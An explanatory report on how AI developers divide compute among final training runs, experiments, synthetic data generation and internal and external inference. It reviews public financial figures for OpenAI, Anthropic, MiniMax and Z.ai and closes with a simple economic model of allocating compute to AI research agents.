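# Reporting how AI developers split their compute between final training, experiments, synthetic data and inference

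## What do AI developers use compute for, and why would a government want to know the split?

An AI developer's compute split is how it divides its total compute among different uses over a stated period, such as a quarter or a year. Compute means the computing work that AI chips do, and developers need it for much more than the training runs behind their released models. They also run experiments, most of which the public never hears about, and use existing models to write training data for new ones. Their staff use models in their work, increasingly through agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision), and customers use them through apps and paid interfaces.

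Developers publish little about how they divide their compute among these uses. Several research groups want them to publish more, mainly because the figures might show whether AI progress is starting to depend more on better methods than on more hardware. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists the distribution of compute as one of fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI systems have taken over AI research and development (R&D).

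### From an idea to a customer

Before changing the mix of web pages, code and textbooks used to train their next model, AI developers test the idea on smaller models. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose such mixes, began with thousands of tiny models. The smallest had 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and took 0.2 GPU-hours each. A GPU is the most common kind of AI chip. A single trial run took 233 GPU-hours at 1 billion parameters and about 1,700 at 4 billion. The experiments in the paper used roughly 34,000 GPU-hours, and preliminary work and failed jobs brought the researchers' estimate for the whole project to about 51,000. All of this is experiment compute, which covers trial runs, tests of ideas, failed runs and models that nobody releases.

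Olmo 3, a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is a good example for the later stages. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) examines its computing records. The institute used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer for synthetic data generation, which means running models to produce text or other data for training. This total includes filtering out problems that the model in training already solved too easily to learn from.

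The model then goes through pre-training, where it learns to predict the next fragment of text (a token) across a very large collection of documents. For the largest Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, the initial phase covered 5.5 trillion tokens. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute's technical report, this phase took nine and a half days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024.

Pre-training yields a model that continues text. Post-training turns it into one that follows instructions or works through problems, partly by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, called rollouts, software scores them, and a training program adjusts the model towards the ones that scored well. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and producing them was so slow that the chips doing the adjusting sat idle about 75 per cent of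 the time. Morrison and colleagues point out that generating a rollout takes the same work as answering a customer. Rollouts still count as training here because their purpose is to change the model.

Final training is the pre-training and post-training that directly produce a released model. An identical run that the developer discards counts as an experiment. Across all the Olmo 3 models, final training took about 1.5 million GPU-hours and development work took about 6.8 million.

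Before and after the final training run, staff evaluate the model on tests of mathematics, coding, safety and so on. Chan and colleagues give evaluation a separate category, but in a split with fewer categories it belongs with experiment compute because it is testing.

Internal inference means running models, including ones not yet released to the public, for the developer's own staff and research agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher used more than $600 of internal inference a day, at the prices customers pay, and that agents in the research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated in its *Data Insights* series that this spending had recently been doubling roughly every month.

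External inference is running models for customers and the public. Everything else is R&D compute, except for the small amount used when staff such as lawyers and accountants use the internal models.

### Three units, three different splits

A developer can state any of these amounts as FLOP, as accelerator-hours or as money. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and it is the usual unit for the size of a training run. An accelerator-hour is one AI chip reserved for one hour, busy or not (the GPU-hours above are accelerator-hours). Two formulas connect the three:

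FLOP = accelerator-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

money = accelerator-hours × price per hour

Utilisation, the share of a chip's maximum speed that a workload achieves, varies a lot. The Italian firm Engineering Group published enough detail about one small model to show this variation. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports that the firm used NVIDIA A100 chips, which have a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. Besides pre-training and post-training, the firm ran a phase for handling long documents and a "mid-training" phase on selected high-quality data. The hours and utilisation below are the firm's, and the shares are calculated from its figures.

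| Phase | GPU-hours | Utilisation | Share of GPU-hours | Share of FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 235,000 | 21% | 92.9% | 96.9% |
| Long documents | 2,000 | 14% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Mid-training | 12,000 | 8% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| Post-training | 4,000 | below 10% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

Mid-training took 4.7 per cent of the hours but only 1.9 per cent of the FLOP, because its chips ran at well under half the speed of those in pre-training. The firm priced every hour at €2, so the shares of money match the shares of hours. But if it had paid a discounted €1 for each mid-training hour (an invented price), mid-training would have been 2.4 per cent of the money. The firm could then correctly report the same 12,000 hours as 4.7, 2.4 or 1.9 per cent of the project, depending on whether it counted hours, money or FLOP.

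The gap between spending and FLOP matters more when the categories are experiments and final runs. Engineers tune a final run to keep the chips busy, while experiments involve waiting, debugging and crashed jobs. For this reason, Denain and Wu (2026) warn in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that equal spending on the two can mean fewer FLOP for experiments. Experiments will therefore tend to make up a larger share of spending than of FLOP.

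Outsiders who convert between units also have to guess the utilisation. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5 to 20 per cent in the body of their article and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. A given number of FLOP costs twenty times as much at 1 per cent utilisation as at 20 per cent.

GPU-hours are an imperfect measure of compute because chips differ. Synthetic data generation for Olmo 3 took 4.9 million GPU-hours, more than three times as many as the final runs, but it ran on AMD processors that drew about 200 watts each, against about 600 for the NVIDIA chips used in training. Morrison and colleagues caution that an hour on one is not directly comparable with an hour on the other, although their overall total of about 13.2 million GPU-hours includes both. Even on the same kind of chip, developers can start counting at different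 points. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 4,977 GPU-hours for one training stage, measured as allocated cluster time, which includes startup and recovery from failures.

### Hardware-led and software-led progress

Progress is hardware-led when capability gains come mainly from using more or better chips, and software-led when they come mainly from better algorithms, data and methods on a given stock of chips.

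One way to measure this is by the number of FLOP a developer needs to reach a fixed score on some test. If that number halves in a year, compute efficiency has doubled. Multiplying the FLOP actually used by the gain in efficiency gives "effective compute", the amount the old methods would have needed to get the same result. For example, if a developer triples the FLOP in its final run and doubles its efficiency, effective compute goes up sixfold. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, hardware accounts for about 61 per cent of that growth (log 3 divided by log 6) and software for the other 39.

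In practice, the effects of better software and more compute are hard to separate. Some improvements help more at larger scale, so a developer must also buy more chips to get their full benefit. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's efficiency gain was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Someone who saw only the larger runs would credit the whole gain to software, though part of it came from scale.

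Software-led progress also needs chips, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments use compute. The compute goes into this search for methods instead of into ever larger final training runs.

### Why the usual instruments favour hardware

Governments that want to follow AI progress mostly look at chips. This is reasonable because chips are physical goods from a few suppliers, and analysts can estimate sales from financial reports and company disclosures. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024. If progress comes from more chips, these figures will track it fairly well.

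They reveal much less about what a given developer is doing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used under half. Chip ownership doesn't show how much compute a developer uses, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some developers mainly rent. When a developer is part of a larger company, outsiders cannot easily tell its chips from the rest of the company's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind uses between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents (an H100 is a widely used NVIDIA chip). Even an exact count would not show whether the chips were training a model, testing ideas or serving customers.

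Chip counts also don't capture gains in how much useful work each chip does. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Some of that gap could come from faster memory and networking rather than software, but a tally of peak chip speeds leaves out both kinds of gain.

Export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to certain countries, can limit how many chips a rival has, but they do not stop its researchers from getting more out of those chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute. However, in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) expect access to compute to matter more if AI systems take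 over AI research, because a developer with more chips can run more automated researchers. On that view, export controls would still be effective when progress came mainly from software, but a government would need to know how the chips were being used to judge how effective.

Thresholds on training compute can also miss capability gains that come from better methods. The EU's AI Act, for instance, attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, about 175 times the 5.7 × 10^22 used for EngGPT2. Hardware-led progress makes training runs larger and brings models closer to the threshold, but better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If, again for illustration, a worrying capability takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP this year and the requirement falls to a quarter within twelve months, a developer could build it next year with 7.5 × 10^24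 FLOP and stay under the threshold.

### What earlier notice would be good for

Toner and colleagues worry most about a case in which AI research speeds up enormously inside a company and outsiders notice little until the resulting systems start to act in the world. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, also expects that such an acceleration could come quickly and with limited warning.

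With some notice, a government could strengthen defences against cyberattacks, draw up emergency plans for a sudden jump in capabilities, and decide whether its rules should cover models that a company uses only internally. Chan and colleagues add that it could make decisions about minimum levels of human involvement in AI research and about adjusting regulatory thresholds to the actual pace of automation. IFP goes further and proposes that government and industry agree in advance on risk thresholds for automated AI research. If a developer crossed one, the government would encourage it to shift compute from the riskiest research to safety work or serving customers. IFP does not claim that it is time to do this yet.

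A plan of that kind needs figures on every use of compute, because chips taken off one activity are moved to another. OpenAI reports that in August 2026 it moved work on its Astra model into more secure research environments. The following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the reinforcement learning workloads it analysed, but increased allocation to other models offset about 85 per cent of that decline. A regulator with figures for Astra alone would have seen a steep cut in activity, even though total use in those workloads had barely changed.

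It is uncertain how early the notice would be. Chan and colleagues class many of their metrics as lagging indicators, which record automation that has already happened. But companies spend R&D compute on a model some months before they release it; Denain and Wu assume a gap of one quarter in their estimates. Prompt reports on the split could therefore lag behind events inside the company and still arrive before the model is released.

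### The hypothesis

The hypothesis being tested is that if progress became software-led, the compute used in final training runs would stay flat while experiments and internal inference took a rising share of the total. If released models keep improving without larger final runs, the improvement must come from something else. Developers look for better methods by running experiments, and they increasingly use agents, which run on internal inference, to design, code and monitor those experiments.

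In an invented example, a developer uses 100 units of R&D compute in one year: 30 for final runs, 50 for experiments, 15 for synthetic data and 5 for internal inference. The next year it uses 200 units, with 30 for final runs, 110 for experiments, 20 for synthetic data and 40 for internal inference. Final runs fall from 30 to 15 per cent of the total, although the amount of compute they use has not changed. Experiments and internal inference together rise from 55 to 75 per cent. In the hypothesis, "flat" refers to the amount and "rising" to the share, so testing it requires totals as well as percentages.

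*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests splitting the experiments category further, so that developers report compute for experiments designed and coded by humans separately from compute for those designed and coded by AI models. In the invented example, this would show which kind of experiment used the extra 60 units.

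## What is publicly known about the split today?

No large commercial developer has published a split as detailed as the one in the invented example. The public figures come from company accounts, stock-market filings and documents that journalists have seen, and most distinguish only between developing models and serving customers. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, which is also Chinese.

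### Where compute appears in the accounts

An income statement groups costs by purpose, so a company's payments for chips are spread across several lines. Cost of revenue covers delivering a product to paying customers, which for an AI developer is largely external inference. The R&D line covers final training runs, experiments, synthetic data generation and internal inference, along with researchers' salaries. Sales and marketing can also include compute, because a company may treat free access to its models as a way to win customers.

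Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* finds compute in all three lines of the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*, Anthropic expected a gross margin (the share of revenue left after server costs) of 50 per cent in 2025 if it counted only paying users and 47 per cent if it also counted free users. On the $4.7 billion of revenue it then expected, serving free users would cost about $140 million.

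Internal inference is harder to find. Developers match the cost of running a model for customers to the sales it brings in, but when their own researchers use the same model on the same chips, there is no sale, and the cost is included in R&D with everything else. If a developer moved $1 billion from experiments to running research agents, its reported R&D spending would stay the same, although this is one of the shifts a government would most want to see.

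Even the division between R&D and serving depends on an accounting rule that outsiders can't check. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware notes that the company does not disclose how it allocates the cost. For example, if a fleet spent 50 hours on research, 40 on customers and 10 idle, a company could defensibly put R&D at 50 per cent of the cost by charging the idle hours to serving, 60 per cent by charging them to research, or 56 per cent by dividing them in proportion to use.

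### OpenAI in 2024

For OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI relied on reports in The Information and The New York Times about documents that the company had shared with investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference compute. It also listed $1 billion for research compute, amortised over "multiple years". Amortising a cost means spreading it over several years of accounts, so the $1 billion was only part of what OpenAI had spent on research compute that year. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure:

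R&D compute = $3 billion + (2 × $1 billion) = $5 billion

Including inference, the total is $6.8 billion, of which R&D is about 74 per cent. The two-year schedule is a guess. By the same reasoning, a three-year schedule would mean $3 billion of research compute and $6 billion of R&D compute.

Epoch AI added training and research together because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes them. The $3 billion for "training" was about six times what Epoch AI estimates the final runs cost. If that estimate is roughly right, OpenAI's "training" must have included a lot of other work, such as trial runs and models the company never released.

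To estimate the cost of the final training runs, Epoch AI looked at models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. The most expensive was probably GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips used for this model than about its FLOP, so it multiplied cluster size by run length and rental price. Its 10th to 90th percentile ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

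Multiplying the three low values gives about $130 million, and the three high values give about $1.2 billion. Both are extreme cases, since all three guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. The geometric middle of the ranges gives about $390 million, which would be most of the roughly $480 million that Epoch AI attributes to all the final runs. The estimate for OpenAI as a whole therefore depends heavily on one training run.

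For the other models, Epoch AI estimated FLOP and converted the estimates into costs. Some of the ranges are very wide. Epoch AI estimated between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP for Sora Turbo, a video model, and assumed that the o-series reasoning models took between 1 and 30 per cent of the compute of the models they were built on.

The figure of about a tenth is therefore approximate. If R&D compute was $4 billion (no adjustment for amortisation), the final runs would be 12 per cent of it, and if it was $6 billion, they would be 8 per cent. Uncertainty about GPT-4.5 matters more, because that model alone could account for anywhere from 3 to 24 per cent of the $5 billion. Even at the high end, most of the money would have gone to things other than final training runs.

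The spending totals are also somewhat uncertain, because the investor documents date from September 2024 and their figures for the last quarter are projections. Epoch AI checked the figures against OpenAI's revenue of around $3.7 billion. Inference spending of $1.8 billion would imply a margin of about 50 per cent, which Epoch AI considers plausible.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and their listing documents state what they spent on R&D compute. Both companies also publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate the cost of the final training runs separately. Denain and Wu converted each model's training FLOP to GPU-hours using an assumed utilisation, then to dollars using an assumed rental price.

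Denain and Wu assumed that the companies used the H800, a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP (an illustrative size), 25 per cent utilisation and a price of $2 per GPU-hour give about 1.1 million GPU-hours and a cost of $2.2 million. The cost rises to $5.6 million with 15 per cent utilisation and a price of $3, and falls to $1.2 million with 35 per cent and $1.50. These utilisation rates and prices all lie within the ranges that Denain and Wu used for pre-training, so the cost would be uncertain by a factor of more than four even if the number of FLOP were known exactly.

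To handle this, they ran the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. In each run, they applied the same utilisation and chip price to every model, reasoning that these mostly reflect market conditions at the time. Errors in these values therefore do not average out across models, since an overestimate of the chip price applies to all of them.

They also had to match spending to models, and they used a one-quarter lag between spending and release. They compared MiniMax's spending from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 with the models it released in 2025. For Z.ai, they compared spending from mid-2024 to mid-2025 with models released from October 2024 to September 2025.

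| | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute spending | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share for final training runs (estimate) | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs (calculated) | $32 million | $27 million |

MiniMax's higher share depends largely on one video model, Hailuo 02. The company has not disclosed enough to determine the model's training compute, and Denain and Wu estimate that this compute cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They think the median is reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training the models that matter most to their business. Without the Hailuo models, the share for final runs falls to 12.2 per cent, close to Z.ai's. If Hailuo 02 cost $51 million, the share would be about 48 per cent, according to a rough calculation from the medians.

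The 12.2 per cent figure is probably too low for MiniMax's work other than Hailuo. Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final runs from the numerator but could not remove its experiments from the denominator, because MiniMax does not report them separately.

In a separate comparison of company spending, Epoch AI gives MiniMax's R&D compute as $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025. Denain and Wu's $141 million is supposed to cover those three quarters and the last quarter of 2024. Both figures can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing in that earlier quarter. If the $141 million leaves out that quarter, the true total is higher and the share for final runs is lower than 22.6 per cent.

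For Z.ai, the same comparison gives $183 million for the first half of 2025 alone. That would leave only about $33 million of the $216 million for the second half of 2024, so spending rose more than fivefold between the two halves. Because spending grew so fast, the result depends heavily on the assumed lag. If Z.ai pays for its models two quarters before release instead of one, they should be compared with much lower spending, which makes the share for final runs much larger. Z.ai's R&D figure also covers only the computing services it bought from other companies. Counting the equipment it owns and leases would lower the share.

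Denain and Wu consider whether a company behind the leaders should spend relatively more on final runs, since it can copy what works and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this idea, but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu conclude that estimates for three companies, with wide error bars, are not enough to decide.

### OpenAI's audited accounts

The writer Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited financial documents and published more recent figures from them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times independently verified the documents, which also show how much of each cost OpenAI paid to Microsoft, its main cloud provider, in 2025.

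| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Paid to Microsoft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.5 | 6.05 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Total | 12.48 | 34.0 | 17.2 |

The 2024 column is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate. R&D compute of $5 billion would leave $2.8 billion of the R&D line for salaries and other costs, and inference of $1.8 billion would leave about $850 million of the cost of revenue for things other than compute. But this is a weak test, because R&D compute of $4 billion or $6 billion would fit within the $7.81 billion R&D line just as well. The accounts also do not show how much of that line went to final training runs.

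Between 2024 and 2025, R&D costs grew about 2.5-fold and cost of revenue about 2.8-fold, so R&D fell slightly, from 75 to 72 per cent of their combined total. These percentages don't show how compute was split, because R&D includes compensation for some very highly paid researchers and the two categories may contain different proportions of compute.

The payments to Microsoft are a closer measure of compute. About 62 per cent of them were for R&D and 35 per cent for cost of revenue. Zitron believes the R&D payments were most likely for training OpenAI's models, but experiments and internal inference would appear on the same line.

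These figures are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate, based on reported figures, that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, with a higher share for R&D in 2024. In the documentation for the same project, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2025 cloud compute spending at $16.3 billion. Half of that is about $8.2 billion, yet OpenAI paid Microsoft alone $10.6 billion for R&D. Its total payments to Microsoft also exceeded $16.3 billion, even though it rented chips from other companies too.

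The payments to Microsoft may include services other than compute, the press reports behind the $16.3 billion may have been incomplete, or OpenAI may have rented more compute for inference than for R&D from its other suppliers. On the available evidence, R&D took between half and two-thirds of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025. The share was about 74 per cent in 2024, so it probably fell, but nobody has published an estimate of how R&D spending was divided in 2025 that is comparable to the one for 2024.

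### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its S-1 prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. That figure covers all uses. Tom's Hardware estimated the R&D portion by subtracting what Anthropic spent on customers.

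| $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving customers (cost of revenue) | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access, at most (estimate) | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | 1.20 | 5.93 |

The last row is a minimum because the subtraction may remove too much. Some of the cost of revenue may not be compute, and the allowance for free access is an upper limit. For early 2025, that allowance nearly equals the $120 million that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports for all of Anthropic's sales, marketing and partnership costs, so Tom's Hardware seems to have counted all of those costs as possible free access.

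By this estimate, training, research and internal use took at least 52 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at least 66 per cent a year later. These minimums don't prove that the share rose, since the true figure for 2025 could have been well above 52 per cent. But if all of the cost of revenue was compute and free access cost nothing, the shares would be 56 and 73 per cent. The resulting ranges, 52 to 56 per cent and 66 to 73 per cent, don't overlap. The share could have stayed flat only if a large part of the 2025 cost of revenue was not compute.

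Over the same period, Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold, while its spending on serving customers rose only about 2.3-fold. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. Tom's Hardware takes this as a sign that a chip shortage, as well as better efficiency, held down serving costs.

An earlier estimate for the whole of 2025 fits these numbers. Epoch AI based it on reports in The Information that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training its models and had a gross margin of 40 per cent. With revenue of $4.5 billion, that margin implies $2.7 billion of inference, for a total of $6.8 billion, of which 60 per cent was R&D. The company's later disclosures make that total plausible. Anthropic spent $4.381 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. If the total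 is right, Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion in the last quarter, between the roughly $2.1 billion of the third quarter and the $3.3 billion of the first quarter of 2026.

Anthropic amended its filing on 2 November with figures for the third quarter of 2026. Sacra reports that compute and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion that quarter, more than in the first half of the year, and $18.808 billion over the first nine months. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* adds that the nine-month total was more than half of the company's $34.502 billion in operating costs. Published accounts of the amendment do not give the quarter's cost of revenue, so they do not provide a more recent split.

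Spending can be an unreliable measure of compute because prices vary. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts, at significantly higher prices than it pays under its multi-year agreements. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives second-quarter compute costs of $5.6 billion. Press accounts of the filing don't give the actual premium for short-term capacity. If it was 50 per cent per hour, and Anthropic bought no such capacity in the second quarter, then the 76 per cent rise in spending between the two quarters would correspond to a rise of only about 46 per cent in chip time.

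The split could be distorted in a similar way if Anthropic bought the expensive capacity to meet customer demand and charged it to cost of revenue. The share of spending on R&D would then fall even if researchers kept the same share of the chips. If Anthropic spread the extra cost over all its workloads, the share would not change. Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near future, so this problem will probably continue.

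### Comparing the companies

The shares below are all calculated from figures from the companies or Epoch AI. Those in the Microsoft row exclude the small payments for marketing and administration.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving customers | R&D share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Investor documents; amortisation assumed |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 64% | Audited accounts; payments to Microsoft only |
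| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | At most $2.4 billion, plus free access | At least 66% | Prospectus and estimate |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Listing documents |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Listing documents |

R&D takes the larger share in every row, but the differences between the rows are harder to interpret. Z.ai's 95 per cent mainly reflects how few customers it had. Its revenue for the half-year was only $27 million.

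OpenAI and Anthropic also account differently for sales through cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic pays for the compute behind these sales and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the compute that Microsoft used to run OpenAI models in its own products, and booked 20 per cent of the revenue. The same kind of customer request therefore added to Anthropic's inference spending but not to OpenAI's.

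Epoch AI's high estimate is that Microsoft's use of OpenAI models took about 25 per cent as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. Counting that use as inference would add a quarter to OpenAI's 2024 spending and lower its R&D share from 74 to 59 per cent. Anthropic's total already includes compute for sales through cloud providers, which made up roughly 10 per cent of it in 2025. Leaving those sales out would raise Anthropic's R&D share from 60 to 67 per cent. This difference in accounting could explain all of OpenAI's apparent lead in the share spent on R&D.

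Even less is known publicly about the other large Western developers. Epoch AI estimates the total compute available to Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, but not how they divide it. By its median estimates, these three together had about 3.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million. So more than half of the five leading developers' computing capacity has no published split, even between R&D and serving customers.

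### Indirect evidence of internal inference

The accounts do not list internal inference separately, so the best available evidence is what developers have chosen to publish about their own staff. OpenAI's figures are the most detailed. It reports that the median researcher used $600 of tokens a day and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The total running time of its agents overtook human working time only in June 2026, and two or three months later it was about three times as high.

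Most of the growth came within a few weeks. Willison (2026), a blog post that reproduces OpenAI's chart, puts the median researcher's daily use at close to zero in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff got access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the increase reflects a new model at least as much as a gradual change in how people work.

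These numbers give a rough minimum for the total. If half of the researchers use at least $600 a day and a tenth use at least $7,000, the average is at least $940 (0.4 × $600 + 0.1 × $7,000). With 2,000 researchers, an invented number, that comes to at least about $690 million a year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, so this internal use would be at least 1.4 per cent of its compute spending. Three more doublings in use would bring it to at least 11 per cent of the same $50 billion.

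This calculation could be too high or too low. It uses customer prices, which include OpenAI's profit, so the actual computing costs less. But a few very heavy users above the 90th percentile could raise the average far above the minimum. OpenAI's figure also covers only the research organisation.

Some internal inference is used to monitor models rather than to do research. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its models takes roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varies a lot between workloads. At that rate, a developer that used 100 units of compute to run research agents and monitored all of them would use about 120 units on internal inference. Stricter monitoring would then look like more automated research unless the developer reported the two separately.

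Anthropic has published less that bears directly on compute. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. This is good evidence that staff use the model heavily but a poor guide to how much compute they use, because the percentage can't rise much further while the inference behind each piece of code can keep growing.

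The number of agents a company runs is also hard to convert into compute. Sacra describes a biology project in which about 950 of Anthropic's agents used 210 million tokens over 21 hours. Even at $50 per million tokens, the highest Claude price Sacra lists, the project would have cost about $10,500, which is only about one and a half times what a researcher at OpenAI's 90th percentile uses in a day.

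## Which changes in the split would point to software-led progress?

Chan and colleagues would watch growth in internal inference most closely, but it is also the hardest use of compute to find in the accounts. Their Metric 12, the distribution of compute usage, divides a developer's FLOP into seven categories: pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment. Synthetic data generation has no category of its own, although it was a large part of the work on Olmo 3. A developer could count it under post-training, experimentation or internal inference.

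Research agents run on internal inference, so its share should grow as AI systems take over more of the research. But a growing company uses more of everything, so Chan and colleagues compare internal inference with external inference to separate automation from growth. Suppose a developer uses 5 units of compute on internal inference and 50 on customers (invented numbers), and both triple within a year. Internal inference has gone up by 10 units, but it is still a tenth of external inference, and the company may be doing research as before. If internal inference had instead gone from 5 to 30 units while external inference tripled, the ratio would have doubled, which growth alone could not explain.

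Chan and colleagues rate the metric's feasibility as moderate to high. Developers already track their compute closely to control costs, and they reserve hardware for pre-training months ahead. Sorting jobs into categories would take more work. They suggest using one program to label each job sent to the cluster and another to label the logs of internal agents. They rate the data's sensitivity as high because competitors could learn how much compute a company has and how productive its research is.

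The paper also cautions that developers may define the categories differently, that market conditions and investors influence how much compute goes to customers, and that the same activity takes less compute after a breakthrough in efficiency. This last limitation is a problem for a metric that relies on internal inference, because a given amount of research takes less inference as AI systems get better at research.

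Chan and colleagues present Metric 12 as evidence of how much research AI systems do, not of how fast AI is progressing. To measure progress, they propose tracking compute efficiency. A company could hand most of its research to agents and still get few better methods.

### A worked illustration

A small model illustrates how better AI researchers could change the split. None of its numbers are estimates for a real company.

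A developer divides a fixed amount of compute, C, between experiments, K, and internal inference, I. Human researchers supply L units of research labour, and each unit of internal inference supplies another A units, so total research labour is L + A·I. A rises when AI systems get better at research or need less compute to run.

The result depends on how easily labour can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, s. If s is below 1, the two are complements, and extra researchers achieve little without chips to test their ideas on. If s is above 1, they are substitutes, and careful thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. With equal weights on the two inputs, research output R is:

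R = [½·K^((s−1)/s) + ½·(L + A·I)^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

At the best split, a small shift of compute between experiments and inference makes no difference to output. One more unit of experiment compute adds output in proportion to K^(−1/s). One more unit of inference adds A units of labour, and therefore output in proportion to A·(L + A·I)^(−1/s). Setting these equal and rearranging gives:

L + A·I = A^s · K

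Since K = C − I, the best amount of internal inference is:

I = (A^s·C − L) / (A^s + A)

If this is negative, the developer does best with no internal inference, because the experiments it would displace are worth more. With C = 100, L = 50, s = 0.5 and A = 4, A^s is 2 and I is (200 − 50) / 6 = 25. The table gives the results for other values.

| A | Internal inference, s = 0.5 | AI share of research labour | Research output | Internal inference, s = 2 | AI share of research labour | Research output |
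|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0% | 67 | 0 | 0% | 73 |
| 1 | 25 | 33% | 75 | 25 | 33% | 75 |
| 4 | 25 | 67% | 100 | 77.5 | 86% | 141 |
| 16 | 17.5 | 85% | 132 | 93.9 | 97% | 438 |

If s = 2, the developer moves nearly all its compute into running AI systems as they get better at research, which matches the intuition behind Metric 12.

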